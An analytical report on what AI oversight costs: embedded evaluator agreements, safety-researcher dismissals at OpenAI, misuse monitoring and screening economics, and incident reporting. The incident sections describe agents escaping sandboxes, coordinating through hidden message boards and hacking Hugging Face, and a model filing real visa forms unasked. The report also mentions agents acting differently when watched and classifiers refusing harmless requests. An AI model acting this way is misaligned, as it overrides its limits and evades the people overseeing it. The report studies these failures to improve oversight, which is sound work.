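| Explaining removals | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can say how they affect its conclusions |

At $150 an hour, six people working full-time for four months would cost about $600,000, not counting processors or the time of OpenAI's own staff. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI can't have a finding removed simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

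The other three agreements differ in scope. METR will study harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had asked for in its October proposal. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce, a non-profit research group, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, for gaps.

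Goodfire develops tools for studying what happens inside a model. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an independent check on OpenAI.

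### Is this "employee-like access"?

Several researchers said OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an assessment can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

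OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that OpenAI had a process for giving them statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

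Ahmad's point has some force. Checkpoints and reward records are probably more useful than a year of Slack messages for finding out whether training rewarded deception. A team of six also has to limit itself to a few questions to answer any of them properly. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because Anthropic also noted it in September and still gave METR wider access a month later. OpenAI's terms are much better than a few days with a shared connection, but they let evaluators speak only to approved staff, a restriction employees don't normally work under.

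Wider access also gives evaluators more to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but Krell notes that those banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. The trouble that three people had with the Hugging Face records suggests he is right about the workload. Six researchers' time for a year would cost about $1.8 million at the same hourly rate, and a team of 30 would cost $9 million.

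By late November, there was little public evidence that Google, Meta or the other signatories of the White House accord had embedded evaluators on comparable terms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is less useful to evaluators if employees fear for their jobs. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

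Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed he was really fired for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Wang said the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

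OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and said, "These decisions were not about them raising safety concerns." The company did not explain the breach further, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

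The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had also published an open letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and don't believe they exceeded their mandate in dealing with outsiders. They asked OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away" from its partnerships with outside auditors.

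Nobody outside OpenAI can settle who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It signed agreements with outside evaluators less than six weeks later, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. After the agreements appeared, Korbak called Altman's September wording "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI's employees now have cause to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. Written rules on what staff may share would help, and would take little more than some lawyers' time.

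### Keeping other people's secrets

Developers may want to restrict access because they worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor. A break-in at a small evaluator could also expose unreleased models from several companies at once. In August, METR (2026) described two incidents that show what protecting against this involves.

METR sorts its data into four categories: published material, work with public models, work with private models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive facts such as release dates and model architecture. It keeps the last two behind internal barriers so that most of its researchers can work with public models without heavy restrictions.

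In March 2026, a researcher with no access to the sensitive categories ran agents on a personal rented server that held a METR API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models. A flaw in an app written largely by AI silently switched off the login check, and an attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time.

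METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce odd error messages. The developer had also given it free credits, which save an evaluator a lot of money but left METR without a bill, which would have been the simplest way to notice. METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key either.

The second incident began in May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to reach unreleased models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. METR turned off nearly all its public services and cut its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. During the same period, it had accidentally exposed a way to query a database. The database was meant to hold only non-sensitive results, but some transcripts from sensitive models had been put there by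 mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and received a bounty. METR believes the attackers never found the flaw and neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information.

METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. It also pays an outside security company, Calif, which checked METR's findings on the first incident and attacked its systems again after the second. METR's other measures include separate servers for public services, more detailed logs, alerts for unusual spending and a review before any researcher puts an app online. It doesn't give the total cost. At $150 an hour each, the two security employees alone would cost about $600,000 a year, as much as the attacker used in three weeks.

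A small evaluator would find that hard to afford. For an organisation with six researchers, hiring two security specialists would increase the staff by a third without adding anyone to test models. In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood avoided part of the problem by working on site under escort, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. This arrangement puts much of the security cost on the developer, but it also leaves the evaluators dependent on the company for their tools and evidence.

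## What does monitoring a released model take?

Outside evaluators study a model for weeks or months. After release, the developer has to watch it for as long as people use it.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) divided monitoring into six kinds in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, based on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company may monitor whether its system still does its job, whether the service stays online, how people interact with the system, whether anyone is attacking or misusing it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society. Workshop participants mentioned "significant costs", but the paper gives no figure. Developers have mostly published figures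 on misuse, so the calculations below cover only misuse. They leave out, for example, the cost of noticing that a model's answers have got worse, which requires correct answers to compare them with.

### From a log entry to a new test

Suppose someone uses the imagined developer's chatbot to write messages for a romance fraud. The service logs the conversation with the time and the account, and a classifier flags the text. Other software finds that a dozen accounts have asked for nearly the same messages, so an analyst can review them as one case. The analyst confirms the fraud and closes the accounts, and the developer may report the case to the police. Researchers then write tests based on the messages to check whether the next model refuses to produce them.

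| Step | Systems | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Storage, access controls, deletion schedules | Data engineers, privacy lawyers |
| Screen | Classifiers, written policies | Machine-learning engineers, policy writers |
| Group | Software that links similar conversations and accounts | Data scientists, investigators |
| Review | A queue of cases, with the relevant passages marked | Reviewers in many languages, subject experts |
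| Act | Account controls, adjustable filters, an appeals form | Enforcement and appeals staff, lawyers |
| Feed back | Test suites, training data | Evaluation researchers, model trainers |

At Anthropic, a Safeguards team does much of this work, including designing the detection systems. The company can warn, suspend or ban users who break its rules, according to Anthropic (2025). Besides classifiers, it uses hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images of child sexual abuse. User reports supply further leads, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains.

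Storing the text is probably the easy part. A service handling 100 million conversations a day, each 2,000 tokens long, would produce about 800 gigabytes of text a day, which is not much for a company of that size. Logging is harder when several companies each hold part of the record. For example, a business may build a product on one company's model, run it on another's servers and connect it to a third's search tool, and none of them sees the whole conversation.

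Participants in the CAISI workshops said companies also struggle to hire qualified people, and one warned that an organisation with too few experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

### The computing cost of screening

Screening takes computing time for every reply, even when no one is misusing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One reads the user's request, and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

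The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. Chemistry questions were affected more than others. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which suggests that covering more dangers means refusing more harmless requests.

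To test the classifiers, Anthropic also ran a bounty programme for breaking the prototype. The programme paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a much cheaper design. A cheap screen checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the cheap screen costs *c*₁ per exchange, the larger one costs *c*₂, and the cheap screen passes on a share *e* of exchanges, then

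average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In an early version, the small screen used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on roughly 10% of exchanges. If *c*₂ is the compute the larger screen uses per exchange, the average was 0.33*c*₂ + 0.10*c*₂ = 0.43*c*₂, with the small screen accounting for 77% of it. The researchers then replaced the small screen with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its reply. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With a probe that used almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of exchanges, the average fell to about 0.055*c*₂, an eighth of the earlier figure.

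| Design | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final design adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4. That fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on running its models, the cost of screening would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. The cheaper design seems to protect at least as well, since attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

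The improvement in wrongful refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to the new 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

Other developers use similar cascades. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a check that took little compute ruled out most candidates. At OpenAI, fast classifiers select material in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model then checks it against written policies.

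These checks can take a lot of computing when they cover many subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the reasoning model used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. If the other 84% ran the product itself, the reasoning model added about 19% to the product's own computing. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts both as it learns more about the risks, so the checks probably take the most computing in the first weeks after a release.

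A smaller developer can estimate its costs from the price of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a screening model that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page lists it at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If the model reads 3,000 tokens for each conversation, including the policy, and writes 200, checking 100 million conversations a day would cost $28,500 daily, or about $10.4 million a year. If a probe sent only 5.5% of them to the model, the cost would fall to about $570,000 a year.

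### How many people would have to read the flags?

Reviewers can easily cost more than the computing. Take an invented service with 100 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its screen catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

- true flags: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- false flags: 99,999,000 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

At five minutes per flag, reading all of each day's flags takes about 8,400 hours, which would require 1,050 reviewers working eight hours each, every day of the year. Every $10 in their hourly pay adds about $31 million to the annual cost. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations they read would be harmful.

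The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* is the share of those that the screen catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations it flags. When *b* is tiny, *f* determines almost everything. Catching 99% of harmful conversations instead of 95% would add only 40 flags a day. Cutting false flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would reduce the number of reviewers to about 114.

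A second screen is a cheaper way to get this reduction. The table shows the result if this screen runs only on the flagged conversations and removes 99% of the false flags, while keeping either all the true flags or 90% of them.

| | First screen only | Second screen keeps all true flags | Second screen loses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags per day | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| False flags per day | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
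| Reviewers | 1,050 | 20 | 19 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 50 | 145 |

If breaks and training take up a fifth of the day, the service needs about 25 reviewers instead of 20. At the OpenRouter price, the second screen costs about $29 a day, so the developer could use a model a hundred times as expensive and still save a lot on staff.

The second screen is risky because nobody sees what it discards, and it may well make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both were trained on similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about attacks than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine different kinds of screen. Neither kind is likely to do well on a type of misuse missing from its training data.

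Reading a random sample of the discarded flags helps reveal such mistakes. If the second screen discards about 99,000 flags and 95 of them are true, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain about one true flag. Reading that sample takes ten more reviewers. The same method would rarely find harmful conversations that the first screen missed, because only about 1 in 2 million of the conversations it never flagged is harmful.

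Grouping flags by account can also reduce the work. Suppose the service has 10 million users who each have ten conversations a day. If false flags were random, only about 450 innocent users would get two or more in a day, while someone who had ten harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least two. In practice, false flags aren't random, and a chemist may trigger the screen every morning. Requiring two flags would also miss a person who needs only one harmful answer.

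The invented error rates are hard to check against published tests. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores of about 76% to 83% for several screening models on two public test sets. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. The invented screen catches 95% of harmful conversations, but its F1 would be below 2% because harm is so rare in its traffic. A score from a test set in which harmful items are common is therefore a poor guide to staffing. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic is better evidence that a false-flag rate near 0.1% is achievable for a narrow subject.

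Anthropic's classifiers refuse requests automatically, which avoids most of this reviewing. At 100 million queries a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals, and no company is likely to have someone read each one. If 1 in 100,000 queries were harmful, as in the invented service, at least 49 out of 50 refusals would be mistakes. Automatic refusal saves the developer the reviewers' pay, but some users have harmless questions refused.

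### Agents that work for hours

The five-minute review time is for a short conversation. An agent can process millions of tokens in an hour, and a person would need around 50 hours to read just one million, which is about 750,000 words. Reviewers therefore need software that picks out the important actions, and they have to trust its selection.

Automatic screening also gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because an action that looks harmless alone can be harmful in context. If a task has *n* steps of *k* tokens each, a screen that rereads the whole history at every step reads

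*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is about 500 million, compared with 1 million if the screen reads each step once. At OpenRouter's price, the reading would cost about $38 instead of 8 cents. Saving the screen's intermediate calculations avoids much of this repetition, as Cunningham and colleagues do for chatbot replies.

False alarms also accumulate. If a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-step task is

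1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A developer that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt most long tasks for no reason. It could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more real problems.

The timing of a check matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. OpenAI sometimes has its reasoning model review a reply after the user has received it, which avoids a delay and still allows the company to step in. An agent, however, may have already deleted files by the time the review is finished. A developer can limit the delay by checking risky actions, such as deleting data or sending money, before they happen and everything else afterwards.

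An agent may also behave differently when it detects monitoring, a problem that Rao and colleagues found in both the workshops and the literature. The monitoring system can have weaknesses too, as the outside review of OpenAI's system showed, so a developer has to red-team it as well as the model. No published budget seems to show what this costs.

Outside companies have even less information. Agents don't yet carry standard identifiers, so a website that receives a suspicious request often can't tell which agent sent it or whom to contact. Identifiers would help, but they would also create a privacy problem, because the time and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify its user.

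### Studying use without reading people's conversations

Screens check for kinds of misuse that the developer already knows about. To discover new kinds, analysts need a broader view of how people use the model, but reading users' conversations would seriously invade their privacy.

Anthropic's system Clio is a compromise between monitoring conversations and protecting users' privacy. One language model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, and is told to leave out anything that identifies the user. A second model turns these descriptions into lists of numbers so that an algorithm can group similar conversations. A third writes a summary of each group, and a fourth grades the summaries from 1 to 5 for how well they protect privacy. Clio also drops groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.

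*Clio* (2024) reports that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, analysing all 100 million of the invented service's daily conversations would cost about $49,000 a day, or $18 million a year. Most questions require far fewer conversations. A sample of a million costs about $490 and gives a good picture of common uses.

The sample is much less useful for finding rare misuse. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a run over 100,000 contains about one, and Clio will remove it because it falls below the minimum group size. To collect 50 harmful conversations, Clio would need to process about 5 million conversations, at a cost of about $2,400, and the 50 would form a group only if they were all similar. Lowering the minimum would show analysts more of the misuse, but it would also make individual users easier to recognise.

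*CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private details can leak from the summaries even with these protections. A developer should probably treat the summaries as sensitive until someone has tested them for leaks, especially if it plans to publish them. Testing takes privacy specialists as well as the model that grades the summaries. The summaries can't establish what a user intended, so an analyst who finds a worrying group of conversations may still need permission to read the originals.

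### What developers publish and what outsiders can't see

Developers publish some of what their monitoring finds. Anthropic (2025) reports that in the second half of 2024 it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

The bans in late 2024 came to about 6,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 62 reviewers every day, so automation probably handled many of them. Reading 36,000 appeals at the same speed would take 3,000 hours, or six months' work for three people.

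It is harder to learn about misuse from these figures. Bans fell by more than a third between the two periods, which could mean that fewer people misused the model, misusers got better at hiding it, or Anthropic changed its rules. The overturned bans were about 4% of appeals and 0.14% of all bans. The 0.14% is a lower limit on the share of bans that were mistaken, because many people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal.

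Reports on particular kinds of misuse give more detail, but they can mislead when it is unclear how the cases were selected. Jengar (2026), in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, relayed Anthropic's finding that 560 of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI in preparing cyberattacks. Since Anthropic banned hundreds of thousands of accounts in the first half of 2025 alone, the 832 must be a small selection, and the 67% figure can't describe banned accounts in general. The cases are still useful to security teams that want to know what attackers try.

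Researchers and governments would need to know how much misuse the screens miss, how often they are wrong and what share of traffic they cover. Developers rarely publish these figures outside technical papers such as those on Anthropic's classifiers. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information on how developers respond when users break their rules, or whether developers explain their decisions.

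Privacy, as well as secrecy, limits what developers share about how their models are used. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and developers often promise business customers that their data will stay private. A developer may also know little about a final product built by another company, because that company sees the users and may report nothing back. That company can also miss some chatbot use if its employees use personal accounts.

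Embedded evaluators can see more, but even the open letter that called for employee-level access made an exception for customers' sensitive data. As a practical compromise, developers could run agreed calculations on their own logs and give outsiders the results, along with a sample an evaluator has checked on site. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems already produce many of the necessary counts. Most of the extra cost would be staff time spent agreeing on definitions, without which one company's count of banned accounts can't be compared with another's.

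The CAISI workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the embedded evaluations and most of today's agents. Participants' complaints about missing information still seem reasonable, but the participants chose to attend, so their complaints don't show how common each problem is.

### Models that anyone can download

Every step of monitoring depends on a log of how the model is used. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer gets no log, has no account to close and can't install a new filter. Workshop participants called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

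Companies that host open-weight models can do part of the monitoring. Many people use these models through a hosting service, which can screen traffic just as a developer does. The host can also use probes, because it has access to the model's internal calculations. OpenAI's free screening models make screening easier for small hosts, although they still pay for the computing and the reviewers. But a user banned by one host can move to another or run the model at home.

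Websites that distribute models can search for and remove modified versions made for abuse, but they can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter publish how many tokens each model handles, which gives some indication of its popularity but not of how people use it. Hidden marks in a model's output could help investigators trace it, but hostile users can often remove them. Reports from victims and journalists reveal some private use, usually after the harm has happened.

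The developer of an open-weight model saves most of the recurring cost of monitoring but has to find more of the problems before release. It can't rely on safeguards that run on its own servers, and other people may retrain the model to remove the built-in ones. Testers therefore need to try the model without safeguards, retrain it themselves for harmful purposes and give it generous token limits.

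A laboratory uplift trial with the 640 or so participants needed to detect a doubling in success would take nearly 100,000 hours of their time, or about $1 million at $10 an hour. At the same wage, the invented service's 20 reviewers cost about $590,000 a year. Paying the participants in one such trial would therefore cost as much as paying the reviewers for about 20 months, not counting the cost of the laboratory.

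A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before releasing the weights. This delays the release and adds the full cost of monitoring for that period, but it gives the developer records of real use while it can still decide to withhold the weights. Those records will understate the risk, because people who want to avoid monitoring have good reason to wait until they can download the model.

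## What does incident reporting need in order to work?

Customers, employees, journalists and victims notice some of the harm that monitoring misses, often before the developer does. Their information is useful only if it reaches someone who can investigate it and get the fault fixed.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm. In a near miss, the system does something that could cause harm, but luck or a quick response prevents it. A hazard is a condition that makes harm plausible, such as a badly isolated test environment, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

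Some events are hard to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Judged by its consequences, this was a near miss, but the model had acted on a live government website that nobody had told it to use, and submitting a different form might have had consequences.

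Near misses are worth reporting because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. They also make up much of what developers have found so far. For example, probably few of the 44 incidents in METR's study of four developers did enough harm to trigger the reporting laws described below.

### What each stage needs

A report goes through six stages, and a failure at any of them can make the others useless.

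| Stage | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, alerts, and people who understand what they are seeing |
| Filing | A common form, a deadline, and protection for the person who files |
| Sorting | Staff who can recognise an urgent case and know whom to tell |
| Investigation | Preserved evidence, and access to models, records and employees |
| Correction | Somebody with the authority to stop a test or order a change |
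| Publication | Rules on what to remove, and a date by which to publish |

Filing is probably the cheapest stage of incident reporting. On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. If every company fills in the same fields, officials can compare cases and notice when two developers have the same problem. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

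Employees need stronger protection than companies, because they can lose their jobs. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). An engineer on another team who notices something strange may not be covered. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, such an engineer might well keep quiet.

Investigators need evidence preserved as it was at the time of the incident. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, tells companies to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could hide the cause of an incident. It also expects companies to answer investigators within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August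 2028.

Investigators sometimes need more than preserved logs. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then find out whether an incident was a freak event or something the model had learned to do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is the best-documented AI incident to have passed through all these stages. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

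| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails |
| 8 July | Agents under test set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
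| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected it before OpenAI, the developer, did. It noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026) reports this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

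Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. One team had seen the message board and the internet access about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know what this team had seen, or didn't grasp its significance. This was therefore mainly a failure to sort reports, and more logs would not have helped unless somebody had connected the team's findings with the July incident.

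OpenAI rebuilt the failed service, which also wiped the agents' message board and removed the clearest sign that agents had been cooperating. Tests resumed before anyone in charge understood the problem.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system during the investigation using what it had learned about this attack, and the next incident may look different.

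#### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour separately. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside analysis is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what the outside investigation required. On 29 July, the three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, such as what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of its models.

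The investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time. Their 144 hours on site would have cost $21,600 at the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled work, so the computing cost more than 18 times as much as their time on site. Even if all three had worked full-time for the four weeks from the agreement to publication, their time would have cost only $72,000.

The investigators needed this computing because the records were too long for people to read. Many transcripts contained several million tokens. If the average was 2 million, reading all 1,300 would take a person about 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators didn't have time to check in full. The investigators also worried that the agents might give a misleading account, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models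 that had taken part in the attack.

A report based only on the first two-day visit would have been much weaker. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received most of the rest on their third visit, when they also had enough computing power to analyse them quickly. An investigation's budget should therefore allow for return visits, because investigators often can't tell what is missing until they have studied the first batch of evidence.

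Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the model either. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside report is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably on what they knew.

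Public authorities could in principle answer that question. California's Attorney General announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

#### What changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also written clearer rules on who may stop a test and approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a system that alerts security and research staff at any hour. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

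OpenAI doesn't say what this system costs. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost about $1.3 million at $150 an hour. The rule involves safety, security and research teams, so one such post in each team would cost about $3.9 million a year. Staff who are on call and can sleep when there are no alerts would cost less. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

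### Breaches that came to light later

After the attack became public, other developers searched their records and found similar breaches. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during misconfigured tests. Matias and Zhang note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that developers had not previously discovered or disclosed such incidents. This is a strong argument for publication, since the other developers learned what to look for from one company's account of a failure.

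OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after it made the connection. Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. OpenAI took longer in a case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Unless the government had found out some other way, it could do nothing about the access in that time.

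In another case, agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters made their connection to OpenAI public in September. OpenAI has since filed a report under EU rules, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but nobody has said which obligation it was meeting.

These cases are too few and too varied to give a typical delay, and they include only incidents that became known. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents.

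### Who has to report, and to whom?

The main reporting duties apply to developers of the most capable models. California's and New York's laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the EU's rule covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
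| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a cybersecurity breach or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | A critical safety incident, with a similar definition |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
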